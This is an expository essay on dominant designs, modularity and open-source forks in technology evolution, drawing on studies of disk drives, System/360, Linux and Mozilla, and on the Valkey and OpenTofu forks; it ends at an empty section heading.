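Anderson and Tushman traced the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They counted an innovation as a discontinuity if it was so much better than the existing technology that no increase in scale or efficiency could make the old one competitive. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, quote the test for a dominant design. One configuration, or a narrow range of them, had to account for over half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

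A single standard generally followed a discontinuity where patents were not a significant factor. A patent can stop rivals from adopting the winning design. Sales always peaked after the standard had emerged. The first version of the new technology never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the best performance available. This lag makes sense if most buyers care more about price and reliability than about top performance.

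The claim that a breakthrough never becomes the dominant design itself may be wrong for glass. To make float glass, workers pour molten glass onto a bath of molten tin, where it spreads into a flat sheet. Uusitalo (2014), in *Float Glass Innovation in the Flat Glass Industry*, followed the industry from almost four decades before this invention to two decades after it. He argues that the original study defined its sub-industries too broadly, and that plate glass and sheet glass were separate. With narrower definitions, the breakthrough, float glass, was also the dominant design.

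### Breakthroughs that make old skills useless

Tushman and Anderson called a discontinuity competence-enhancing if it builds on what established firms already know, and competence-destroying if it requires new skills and knowledge. A larger oven builds on a baker's skills, but a bread factory run by chemical engineers makes those skills much less valuable.

Anderson and Tushman expected the era of ferment to last longer after a competence-destroying change than after a competence-enhancing one. They also expected newcomers to introduce the eventual standard after a competence-destroying change, and established firms to introduce it after a competence-enhancing one. Their earlier study of airlines, cement and minicomputers, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, supported a related prediction that competence-destroying changes bring more new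 firms into an industry and drive more old ones out. The airlines had no competence-destroying innovations, so that evidence comes only from cement and minicomputers.

Even a modest change can defeat an established firm if it alters how the parts of a product fit together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark called this kind of change architectural innovation in 1990. For a maker of ceiling fans, better blades are an incremental innovation and central air conditioning is a radical one. A small portable fan is an architectural innovation because it has much the same parts in a different arrangement.

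Henderson and Clark studied every maker of photolithographic aligners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, through five generations of the product. According to Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, no firm that led in one generation figured prominently in the next. Henderson and Clark attribute this to the way a firm builds its knowledge of how parts interact into its departments and channels of communication. The routines that serve as the firm's memory can then hide a problem. For example, if lens designers have always asked frame designers the same three questions, nobody may notice that a new arrangement of the parts requires a fourth.

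Ignorance is only part of why established firms struggle with new technologies. Utterback reports that most threatened firms invest in the new technology, often with considerable skill, but continue to invest more in the old one. IBM's laboratories were years ahead in developing RISC, a simpler and faster kind of processor, yet Sun Microsystems brought out a RISC workstation three years before IBM did. Managers at an established firm have products, jobs and influence to lose, so the truce built into the old routine also holds them back.

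### Who survives a dominant design

William Abernathy and James Utterback introduced the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s, in work on the car industry. At first, producers make small numbers of very different products and compete by offering new features. Then one of them combines features from several earlier products into a model with broad appeal, and rivals have to imitate it or leave the market. Once they are all making similar products, they compete on price and shift their effort from product innovation to process innovation, which means finding cheaper ways to make the product.

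If this is right, firms should find it harder to survive after a dominant design appears. Suárez and Utterback (1995), in *Dominant Designs and the Survival of Firms*, tested this in six industries. They asked an expert on each industry to name the dominant design and its date, without showing them the data on firms. The design had a strong effect on survival, and firms that entered before it were less likely to fail than later entrants. But the experts knew how each contest had ended, which may have influenced their choices.

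Hard disk drives offer a more detailed test. Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, recorded which technologies each manufacturer used, year by year. Of the 141 firms that made drives at some time between 1976 and 1990, only 24 were left at the end. By then, 98% of drives had the same four features:

- a sealed housing for the whole drive, which IBM had introduced in 1973;
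- a flat motor under the spindle;
- a motor that could adjust the position of the heads continuously;
- control electronics built into the drive.

Firms that adopted the key elements of this design were more than twice as likely to survive as those that ignored it. Part of this result may be circular, because Christensen and colleagues identified the dominant design partly from what the survivors' drives had in common. But circularity can't explain why some features mattered more than others. All four became standard, yet the sealed housing and the built-in electronics, which changed how the parts worked together, mattered most for survival. New components made no significant difference. That fits Henderson and Clark's argument, although better-managed firms may have adopted a new architecture sooner.

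### Shakeouts without a dominant design

The dates fit the theory less well. The number of drive makers peaked at just over 50 in 1983 and roughly halved by 1989. Christensen and colleagues date the dominant design to 1983 because a new firm, Maxtor, announced the first drive with all four features that year. But the design was not yet dominant when only one firm had announced it. One of the features, built-in intelligent electronics, was itself new that year, in a drive announced by Quantum. By Anderson and Tushman's 50% test, the complete design became dominant after the shakeout had begun.

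In *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue that firms often start to leave an industry long before a dominant design emerges. They suggest that a key cause is a single product that sells unexpectedly well and forces competitors to reposition themselves.

Klepper, who compiled the genealogy of American carmakers, explained shakeouts by the advantage large firms get from cost-cutting research. If a research project costs $1 million and makes each disk drive $10 cheaper to produce, a firm that makes 200,000 drives a year recovers its money in six months, but one that makes 10,000 needs ten years. Large firms therefore do more of this research, which lowers their costs and lets them expand further. As prices drop, small firms and newcomers can no longer make a profit. In this explanation, a shakeout can happen even if the firms never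 agree on a design.

Klepper's account also predicts that early and experienced entrants will do best, but the evidence is mixed. In disk drives, firms that entered many years before the dominant design were more likely to fail than those that entered just before it. Bayus and Agarwal (2007) found that among early entrants to the personal computer industry, companies from other industries outlived start-ups, but among later entrants the start-ups did better. Early entry and experience seem to help only in some periods, perhaps because a firm that has learned to make one kind of product must unlearn what it knows when the standard changes.

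The two explanations can also work together, since a cost saving is worth more when a firm can apply it to a single standard product. A shakeout in an industry whose products stayed diverse would support Klepper's explanation, while one set off by a dominant design even where large firms had no cost advantage would support Abernathy and Utterback's.

### What counts as a dominant design

Murmann and Frenken reviewed all the empirical studies of dominant designs they could find, and found that the studies used the term differently. In cars, the dominant design could be the internal combustion engine, which beat steam and electricity by 1902, or the V-8 engine of the 1930s, or the all-steel closed body. In video recorders, it was the scanning head in one study and the VHS tape format in another. The same industry may have gone through one cycle or several, depending on what counts as the dominant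 design.

Researchers also disagree about whether technologies change in cycles. Abernathy and Utterback thought a dominant design emerged only once in the life of a product. In some industries it didn't last. Aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Both then became more varied as people found more uses for them.

Murmann and Frenken treat a product as a hierarchy of parts within parts, each of which can go through its own cycle. They define the dominant design by the core parts, those that affect many of the product's functions. In a bakery, a different oven would change the crust, the fuel bill and the number of loaves per hour, whereas a different door handle would change very little. Designers seldom replace a core part successfully, because a change that improves one function is likely to harm another. Once the core parts have settled,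 designers work on the rest.

This explains how an industry can be stable and inventive at once. Disk drives kept improving rapidly after 1983, but mostly through better components in the same architecture. The same idea also makes the theory harder to refute, because a complicated product has so many parts that some will nearly always have settled. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the part and the test before looking at the results.

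### An attempt at prediction

Another complaint is that people recognise dominant designs only afterwards. Anderson and Tushman accept this, and their test takes at least four years to apply. Historians can work with hindsight, but a theory that could pick the winning design during the era of ferment would be much more convincing.

He, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks*, studied 3,430 mobile phones sold in China from 2001 to early 2021. They counted a feature as dominant if more than half of one year's new phones had it, and tried to identify phones that had such a feature in the year it first appeared, before anyone could know it would spread. They linked every phone to every phone of the following year, rather than drawing a family tree, and weighted each link by how many features the two shared. They trained a neural network on the phones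 up to 2016, tuned it on those from 2017 and 2018, and tested it on 850 phones from 2019 to 2021.

Of these phones, 192 had a feature that was about to become dominant. Over 20 runs, the program found 93% of them on average, but it also wrongly picked 537 of the other 658 phones, so only 35% of its answers were correct. Rejecting every phone would have been right 77% of the time. The program's picks were right 25% of the time, compared with 23% for picking at random. With a different division of the training years, 30% of its picks were right, but it missed three in ten of the phones that had such a feature.

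The test was also fragile. In 83 of the 192 phones, the only successful feature was a particular processor speed, which counted as dominant because it was common among the 33 phones released in the first weeks of 2021. The definition did not include sales, so a feature could be dominant even if hardly anyone bought the phones that had it. The study therefore gives little reason to think that anyone can yet predict a dominant design from product features alone.

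### Selection or lock-in?

If network effects are strong, features alone should be a poor guide anyway. A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful as more people own it or something compatible with it. The replicator equation can include this if a design's growth rate depends on its market share as well as its quality:

*f*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *bx*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the growth that design *i* would achieve on its merits, *x*ᵢ is its share, and *b* is the strength of the network effect. Suppose design A would grow by 5% a year on its merits and design B by 3%, and *b* is 0.2. If A has 40% of the market, it grows by 5 + 8 = 13%, while B grows by 3 + 12 = 15% and pulls further ahead. A wins only if it starts with more than 45%. Without the network effect, A would win from any starting share. Either way, a historian would see rival designs, then a winner, then a long period of small improvements.

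The cycle by itself is evidence that designs compete, but it doesn't show why one wins. Dominant designs also lag behind the best available performance, which doesn't settle the question because either lock-in or ordinary customers choosing the best compromise between performance and price would produce that lag. If the winning design got its early lead by chance, lock-in would be closer to drift than to selection.

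Network effects among customers cannot explain why cement makers settled on standard kilns, because someone buying cement doesn't care which kiln other buyers' cement came from. The motors that move a disk drive's heads are a similar case. In 1982, 42% of new drives used stepper motors, which were cheap but moved in fixed steps. Disks expand as they warm up, so the data drifted out of line with the steps unless designers left wide gaps between the tracks. By 1987 the vast majority of new drives again used motors that adjust continuously. A computer's owner doesn't need to know which motor is in the drive, so this looks like selection on merit, though much of it may have happened through manufacturers changing their designs rather than going out of business.

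Video recorders are the usual example of lock-in. Sony's Betamax was on the market before JVC's VHS, and Suárez and Utterback say that JVC was behind technologically until the mid-1970s. JVC then licensed VHS to many other manufacturers, and each new owner gave others more reason to choose the same format. Early VHS machines could also record for longer than Betamax machines, so VHS may have won partly on merit.

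To distinguish merit from lock-in, researchers would need sales figures, prices and performance data for every rival design from the beginning, including the failures. They could then check whether a design's existing market share helped it grow, after allowing for its quality. Separate national markets would be especially useful. Merit would be the likelier explanation if the same design won everywhere, even where it started behind, and lock-in would be likelier if each country settled on whichever design happened to lead there first.

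*Linking Increasing Returns to Industry-level Change*, a Massey University thesis, compared pairs of industries that served the same final customers. In each pair, one industry had increasing returns, meaning that success made further success easier, and the other did not. The industries with increasing returns changed more often, which is surprising if lock-in tends to keep a technology in place. But an industry can change often and still adopt the worse design each time, so the frequency of change cannot replace records of the designs that lost.

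## Does modular design make technologies easier to improve?

Disk drives kept improving after their architecture settled because engineers could replace one component without redesigning the rest. Engineers call this modularity, which means dividing a system into parts with so few dependencies between them that each can be changed separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained its value with a story about two watchmakers.

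### Hora, Tempus and the clicking safe

Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, the watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies instead of one, but when he answers the phone he loses only his work on the current assembly.

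Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption at each part and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The correct figure is about 2,000. If *p* is the chance of interruption, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add before he gets *n* in a row is:

[1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1] / *p*

This gives an average of 2.32 million parts added for each watch Tempus finishes. Hora adds an average of 10.6 parts for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for the whole watch. Simon counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is roughly how many Hora loses when the phone rings, but nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts. At five seconds a part, Hora finishes a watch in about 100 minutes, while Tempus needs 134 days of continuous work.

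The slip does not damage Simon's argument. Hora's advantage depends far more on how often the phone interrupts the work. If the chance of interruption is one in 1,000, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

Simon applied the same reasoning to evolution. Complex things arise much faster when the intermediate stages are stable. He thought hierarchies are common in nature because, among complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve. His example of a safe is closer to invention than the watchmaker example, because the watchmakers already know what they are building. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The clicks help only because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the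 others.

Few real systems divide cleanly into separate parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. In his example, a building has rooms with thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room all reach the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days.

Near-decomposability should make a design more evolvable, meaning better able to produce useful variants. Suppose a change to one part has a separate 50% chance of spoiling each part that depends on it. If one part depends on it, half of all changes do no damage elsewhere, but if ten parts do, the share falls to less than one in 1,000.

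### Design rules and hidden modules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark turned this idea into a theory of how people design in their book *Design Rules* (2000), which used the computer industry as its evidence. They mapped a design with a dependency matrix, in which a mark shows that the item in the row depends on the item in the column. For a bakery that sells boxed loaves, it might look like this:

| | Flour | Rising time | Baking time | Box | Label |
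|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | – | x | | | |
| Rising time | x | – | x | | |
| Baking time | x | x | – | x | |
| Box | | x | x | – | x |
| Label | | | | x | – |

The bread and the packaging are almost separate, but three marks connect them, because the loaf has to fit the box. If the owner rules that every loaf must be 25 centimetres long, those three marks disappear. The bakers and the box designer can then work without consulting each other, as long as both follow the rule.

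In an interview on The Innovation Show, Baldwin defines a design rule as an explicit constraint that lets people who had no part in the original design make things compatible with it. Everyone must be able to see the rules, but the inside of a module can stay hidden. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Baldwin and Clark point out that designers can therefore replace an early version of a hidden module with a better one later. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) say that dividing a design into modules serves to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future.

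The book lists six "operators", or moves that designers can make, with examples from computing:

- Splitting divides a design into modules, as IBM did with its System/360 computers.
- Substituting replaces one version of a module with another. Users of personal computers replaced the VisiCalc spreadsheet with Lotus 1-2-3, and later with Excel.
- Augmenting adds a module that does something new, as VisiCalc did for the personal computer.
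- Excluding leaves modules out. Digital Equipment Corporation did this in its minicomputers and let buyers add more later.
- Inverting takes a function buried in several modules and makes it a common resource, as the Unix operating system did for the programs that ran on it.
- Porting makes a module work in other systems. Programmers rewrote Unix in the language C so that it could run on different makes of computer.

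Baldwin later concluded that practitioners hardly ever used the operators. People tend to change several things at once, because one change may be worthless without another.

Baldwin and Clark compared the improvement of modules with biological evolution because many parts change at once, in small steps, and nobody fixes the result in advance. But designers have goals, and they test their own variants before customers see them. Organisms can also be evolvable, but designers make modular products evolvable on purpose. They build the framework within which the modules evolve, deciding beforehand which features may vary and which must stay the same.

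### Why separate experiments are worth more

Suppose a company redesigns both modules of a product, and each new version is equally likely to raise or lower the product's value by $1 million. If the company cannot separate the modules, it must accept or reject both changes together. It gains $2 million in the one case in four where both are improvements, and otherwise it gains nothing, so the expected gain is $0.5 million. If it can separate them, it keeps only the improvements, and the expected gain is $0.5 million per module, or $1 million in all, for the same design work.

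The gap widens with more modules. With ten, the expected gain is $5 million if the company can choose module by module and about $1.2 million if it cannot. Baldwin and Clark's general version assumes that results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* for each module. If designers try *k* new versions of each of *n* modules and can always keep the old one, then:

Gain from choosing whole designs = √*n* × *σQ*(*k*)

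Gain from choosing each module = *n* × *σQ*(*k*)

Here *Q*(*k*) is the expected gain from the best of *k* trials, in standard deviations. The modular design does better by a factor of √*n*, which is 5 for 25 modules. Designers can widen the gap by running more trials on the most promising modules. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark estimated that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as an equivalent integrated one.

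*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* limits such reasoning to cases where designers cannot tell in advance which version will be best but can rank the versions afterwards. The formulas above leave out the cost of writing the rules and testing the modules together, and they assume that a better module is better whatever surrounds it.

### What System/360 did to IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a single range of processors for all of the company's markets. Every processor in the range could run the same programs, so customers could buy a larger machine without rewriting their software. IBM also standardised the connections between processors and other equipment, such as disk drives.

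Rival companies soon began selling drives and other devices that plugged into IBM's connections without its permission. The connections were too simple to patent. IBM won most of the resulting lawsuits, but by then its rivals were well established, and customers had come to expect open connections. Gene Amdahl, one of System/360's chief architects, left in 1970 to found a company that made compatible processors.

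Baldwin and Clark count twelve new branches of the computer industry that appeared between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 firms had entered by 1980, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. That year, the other firms' combined market value overtook IBM's. Whether System/360 was a success depends on the measure, because IBM's share of the industry shrank while its design rules spread to other firms' products.

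It is hard to say how much of this the design caused, because the market was also growing fast and IBM was under antitrust pressure. Baldwin later accepted that the argument rested on one case and on the order of events. She and Lyra Colfer then reviewed 142 cases from other studies and found that organisational boundaries followed module boundaries in about two-thirds of them. The exceptions included firms that trusted each other enough to work closely on a single module.

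Her second volume, *Design Rules: How Technology Shapes Organizations* (2024), changes the method as well. The old formulas needed a figure for *σ*, which nobody could estimate for a new technology, so Baldwin relies on results that hold for any probability distribution. She also replaces most of the matrices, which were laborious to compile, with simpler maps of essential components, such as the flour in a cake, and optional ones, such as the icing. The book is also less one-sided about modularity, since it tries to explain why large integrated corporations dominated most of the twentieth century before networks of specialised firms did so well.

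### Linux, Mozilla and parts that are hard to remove

Matrices are easier to compile for software, because a program can extract the dependencies from the code. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin compared Linux, an operating system written largely by scattered volunteers, with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a company's product. They calculated the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. It was about 5% for Linux and 17% for the first public version of Mozilla. After programmers redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, its share fell below 3%.

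An operating system and a browser do different jobs, so the first comparison doesn't prove that volunteers write more modular code. The comparison of Mozilla with its earlier version is more convincing. It shows that people can deliberately make an existing design less interconnected within months, but it doesn't measure how fast the browser improved afterwards.

The same researchers came closer to measuring evolvability in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, which followed a commercial program through six major releases. Tightly connected components were more likely to survive from one release to the next. They also gained more unexpected dependencies, a sign that they needed more maintenance. In studies of selection in technology, then, a component may have survived because it was hard to remove, even if a better one existed.

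### How connections slow the fall in costs

Costs often fall by a steady percentage each time an industry's total output to date doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models why this percentage differs between technologies. In the model, each component has a cost between 0 and 1. Changing one component also changes others that depend on it, so each attempted improvement draws new random costs for a group of *d* components. Engineers keep the change only if the group's total cost falls.

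If every cost is equally likely, a random replacement for a single component that costs 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of being cheaper. For three connected components that cost 0.1 each, the chance that a random set of replacements is cheaper is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220. Over many attempts, this leads to:

*c* ∝ *y*^(−*α*), where *α* = 1/(*γd*\*)

Here *c* is cost, *y* is the number of attempts, *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and *d*\* is the complexity of the design. When every group is the same size, *d*\* equals *d*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost when components are independent, but cuts it by only 21% when they change in threes and 11% when they change in sixes. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.1% of its original level with independent components, 10% with groups of three and 31% with groups of six. The total number of components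 does not affect the long-run rate.

When groups differ in size, the slowest-improving component determines how fast the whole technology improves. A component can improve through any group it belongs to, so its rate of improvement depends on the smallest of those groups, and *d*\* is the largest of these minimum sizes across all components. A single bottleneck also makes progress erratic, because successful changes to it are rare but can be large. A technology can therefore go through long pauses and sudden advances without any contest between rival designs. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting bursts of progress as cycles.

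Costs usually fall by about 20% each time total output doubles, which fits the model if *γd*\* is 3. This is weak support, because independent components that are hard to improve would give the same figure as easier ones connected in threes. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing the matrices of many technologies with their cost records, assuming that differences in *γ* average out. Researchers would still need to measure attempts at improvement, for which total output is only a rough substitute. The model also assumes blind trial and error within a fixed pattern of connections, but engineers use what they know to guide their choices, and Mozilla's programmers changed the pattern.

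### When modularity goes too far

Patent data suggest that the most modular designs are not always the best. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson estimated how interdependent an invention's components were from how readily earlier inventors had combined them with others, and judged usefulness by later citations. They found that intermediate modularity tended to produce the most useful inventions, according to *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004). *The dangers of modularity* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2001) stresses that breakthroughs are more likely to come from interdependent parts. Both can be true if interdependent parts produce more failures along with a few exceptional successes. Citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, since inventors may cite a patent that never led to a good product.

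Designers can also draw the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a product with 30 yes-or-no design decisions, which formed five groups of six with weak links between the groups. Each design team controlled one module and tried one change per period, keeping it if its own module improved. After 100 periods, five teams whose modules matched these groups had raised average performance from about 0.5 to 0.680. A single team controlling all 30 decisions reached 0.663 and had caught up by period 1,000. With thirty teams controlling one decision each, performance fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575.

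The thirty teams kept undoing one another's work. Likewise, one baker might shorten the rising time because there is plenty of yeast, while another cuts the yeast because the dough has plenty of time to rise. Each change makes sense alone, but together they produce a flat loaf. Three or six teams did about as well as five, so small mistakes in choosing the number of teams did little harm.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, having too many modules did less harm than having too few when firms could only copy modules from one another, but more harm when teams also made their own changes. They therefore advise designers who are unsure to err towards fewer modules. The simulation probably makes this look easier than it is, because it leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a large team.

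Intel made this kind of mistake with its Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it, in groups that each designed a module. When they first fitted the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem, but when engineers then sped up signals in one module, they disrupted the timing in others. A single change could affect the work of hundreds of people. Simon's near-decomposability is a property of the system, so a manager can't create it by dividing up the staff.

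Even with the right boundaries, a modular product may perform worse than one whose parts fit each other exactly. Early cars had a separate frame, so manufacturers could put different bodies on the same chassis. Most passenger cars now combine the body and frame in one piece, which is lighter and stiffer but harder to vary. Buyers pay for how a car drives today, so competition may eliminate a design that would be easier to improve later, unless a manufacturer plans far enough ahead to keep it. Many pickup trucks still have separate frames, which let manufacturers offer different cabs and beds on the same base.

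## Open-source forks, where copying is exact and free

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a whole program, change it and pass on the result. A fork is a project that starts from a copy of another project's code and then develops separately. By contrast, a carmaker that wants a rival's truck frame has to buy it or work out how to make one.

In studies of copied routines, it can be unclear whether a new franchise outlet failed because its staff copied the template badly. But a fork starts with the same code as its original, so if one thrives and the other dies, poor copying of the code cannot be the reason.

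### Copies for contributing and copies for leaving

Most forks do not compete with the original. On GitHub, the main website for open-source projects, a programmer who wants to fix a bug usually copies the project, makes the change in the copy and asks the project's maintainers to accept it. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) calls this a social fork. In a hard fork, the developers maintain the copy as a separate project, either to compete with the original or to serve different users.

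Zhou and colleagues searched for hard forks among the 47 million forks on GitHub in June 2019. They looked for signs of independence, such as a new name, contributions from outsiders, or at least 100 changes of the fork's own, and excluded forks starred by fewer than three users. This left 15,306 hard forks, or about one fork in 3,000. When they checked 300 of these by hand, about 95% seemed to be correctly classified. The vast majority of GitHub forks never change after creation, and some people fork a project merely to bookmark it, so the number of times a program has been forked is a poor measure of its reproductive success.

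Many hard forks begin as social ones. More than half of the 18 maintainers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had meant to contribute to the original project but carried on alone, typically because its maintainers ignored or rejected their changes. Programmers used to regard forking as a last resort because it split a community and duplicated work. The interviewees shared some of these worries but mostly thought well of forking.

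### How often forks survive

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, used a stricter definition, which required a fork to have its own name, branch of the code, website, mailing lists and developer community. They found 220 such forks through the English Wikipedia. The most common reason for forking was technical (27%), usually because the maintainers had refused a new feature. Another 20% of forks took over a project that its developers had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon, 13% aimed to give the community more say, and 11% arose from legal issues such as licences. These reasons overlap. For example, one group forked the chat program Pidgin because its developers would not let users resize the text box by hand, but the group had broader disagreements with them too.

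Their figures on outcomes cover 218 forks. The right-hand column leaves out the 44 that took over abandoned or failing projects, since those originals had little chance of surviving anyway:

| Outcome | All forks | Without takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Both survived | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork survived | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original survived | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither survived | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
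| The two merged | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

In the right-hand column, the fork survived in 116 cases out of 174 and the original in 125. This is surprisingly even, given that the original starts with the name and the users. But people rarely write about a fork that fails in its first month, so Wikipedia is likely to over-represent successful forks. For example, all 44 takeovers in the survey were still active, whereas Zhou and colleagues found 1,052 forks of inactive projects on GitHub, 40% of which lasted no more than six months.

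Both projects also survived far less often on GitHub, in under 9% of cases. In 48%, the original was still active when the two split but the fork outlived it, and in 44% the fork stopped first or never really got going. Even these forks had at least three stars, so neither survey shows how a typical new hard fork fares.

A perfect copy of a program can still fail if it has too few maintainers. Suppose users report 50 bugs a month, and each maintainer can fix five a month. The original's ten maintainers keep up. A fork with the same bugs but only two maintainers fixes ten a month, so after a year it has 480 unfixed bugs. It could copy the original's fixes, but this gets harder as the two programs' code diverges.

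A fork also starts without the original's users. Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022), in *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, compared Android apps with forks that other developers had published in the same app store. Of the 38 originals, 27 had at least 10,000 downloads, while 10 of the 54 forks did. Part of the gap must come from the originals' head start. When developers abandon the original, a fork can overtake it. In one JavaScript example, 2,046 other packages relied on the fork and 97 on the original.

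### What passes between a fork and its original

GitHub has tools that make it easy for forks and their originals to keep exchanging changes. Yet Businge and colleagues found that changes had passed in either direction in only 35% of 54 pairs of Android originals and forks, 21% of 590 pairs written for Microsoft's .NET platform, and 11.5% of 10,357 JavaScript pairs. Zhou and colleagues found exchanges for about 16% of hard forks across GitHub. Most of that 16% only took changes from the original, and fewer than a quarter only sent changes back. All these figures are probably too low, because a programmer can copy a fix by hand without leaving a trace.

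Businge, Zerouali and colleagues (*Variant Forks*, 2022) surveyed 105 people who maintained forks of projects that were still active, to find out what blocks exchange between forks and originals. In 72% of cases, none of the original's developers had helped to maintain the fork in its first six months, and about half of the respondents said the two teams had never discussed where the projects were going. The obstacles included technical differences, incompatible licences and maintainers of the original who ignored or refused the fork's changes. One respondent had sent the original a large set of changes in February 2018, and by October 2021, after 218 comments, its maintainers had neither accepted nor rejected them.

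This separation wastes work. Marlin, a program that runs 3D printers, fixed one problem two years after one of its forks had. But exchanging improvements can make a fork dependent on the original. One developer told Zhou and colleagues that he didn't consider his fork independent, though it contained more than 1,500 changes of its own, because he relied on the work of the original's many hundreds of developers.

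If all of a fork's changes go back into the original, the two lines become one again. Another respondent to the *Variant Forks* survey had forked a project after its maintainer failed to answer. The maintainer accepted the fixes about a month later, and the respondent closed the fork. Larger projects seldom reunite, and when they do, one side's code usually disappears. EGCS, a fork of the GNU project's compiler GCC, was technically better, so GNU adopted it as the official GCC and dropped the old code. Linux developers also forked GNU's C library, a basic component of Linux systems, but later gave up their fork and returned to GNU's version. GNU could not take in the fork's improvements because it was unclear who had written them. Anyone tracing these lineages by name would think that both forks had ended, although EGCS's code survived as GCC.

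### Valkey takes Redis's contributors

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory, which makes it very fast. On 20 March 2024 the company behind it, Redis Ltd., replaced its open-source licence with terms that stop competitors from selling Redis as a service. Eight days later, six contributors from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent launched a fork named Valkey, built from the last version released under the old licence. The non-profit Linux Foundation became its host.

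Dawn Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted everyone who made at least five commits (recorded sets of changes). In the year before the new licence, 12 outsiders made 54% of the commits to Redis and six employees made 28%, though the employees added far more lines of code. In the following six months, no outsider made five or more commits. Valkey had 29 contributors who did, at ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis.

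They brought plans and a system of governance as well as their knowledge of the code. According to Techzine, Valkey's first plans included features that contributors had wanted to add to Redis but couldn't. Valkey's *Documentation* traces its system of governance to the one Redis had adopted in 2020. The fork could not keep the Redis name, because Redis Ltd. owned the trademark. It also had to win users, but some of its backers already ran Redis-compatible databases for customers and could offer those customers Valkey instead.

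Two years on, Valkey is doing well. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) notes that forks typically decline soon after they start, but finds that Valkey has received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months. Amazon alone had 30 contributors. By Valkey's own count, 346 people were active in the project in 2025, including people who contributed in ways other than writing code. Downloads of its packaged version rose from more than 5 million after one year (Linux Foundation, *Forking Ahead*) to over 100 million after two (AWS, *Valkey turns two*). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an interest in Valkey's success, and automated systems may download the same program many times, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

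Redis survived too. In 2025 it added an open-source licence again, and its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, returned as a major contributor. The new licence is stricter than the old one, so Valkey cannot take Redis's new code without accepting the stricter terms for that code, while Redis can still copy Valkey's. The two databases remain largely compatible, but *What is Valkey?* (Tessier, 2026), an article published by Redis, describes "different teams, different roadmaps, and increasingly different feature sets".

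### OpenTofu starts without Terraform's developers

Terraform lets engineers describe the servers and networks they need in text files, and then sets them up. Its owner, HashiCorp, gave up its open-source licence in August 2023, and a group of users started a fork, OpenTofu, within weeks. More than 100 companies had backed the campaign against the new licence. But Foster found that none of the fork's contributors had contributed to Terraform, which was written almost entirely by HashiCorp's employees. In the first year, 31 people made at least five commits to OpenTofu, and 19 of them, at three companies, added four-fifths of the new code. All three companies sell services for managing the kind of setup Terraform creates, so they had a strong reason to pay for the work.

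OpenTofu also needed its own online registry for the plug-ins that connect it to cloud services. According to a blog post, TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026*, the registry now offers more than 2,000 plug-ins, and the fork's users include Boeing and Capital One. Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025*, a survey of engineers, found that Terraform still led the market but was losing its dominance. Neither source is strong evidence of how many people have switched.

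Amazon built a community differently when it forked the search engine Elasticsearch to create OpenSearch in 2021, after a similar licence change. Only nine of the previous year's Elasticsearch contributors later worked on OpenSearch, and five of them were already Amazon employees. Seven Amazon employees added 80% of the new code in the first year. By 2023–24 the share from Amazon's regular contributors had fallen to 63%, and in September 2024 Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation.

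### Copying code and reproducing a project

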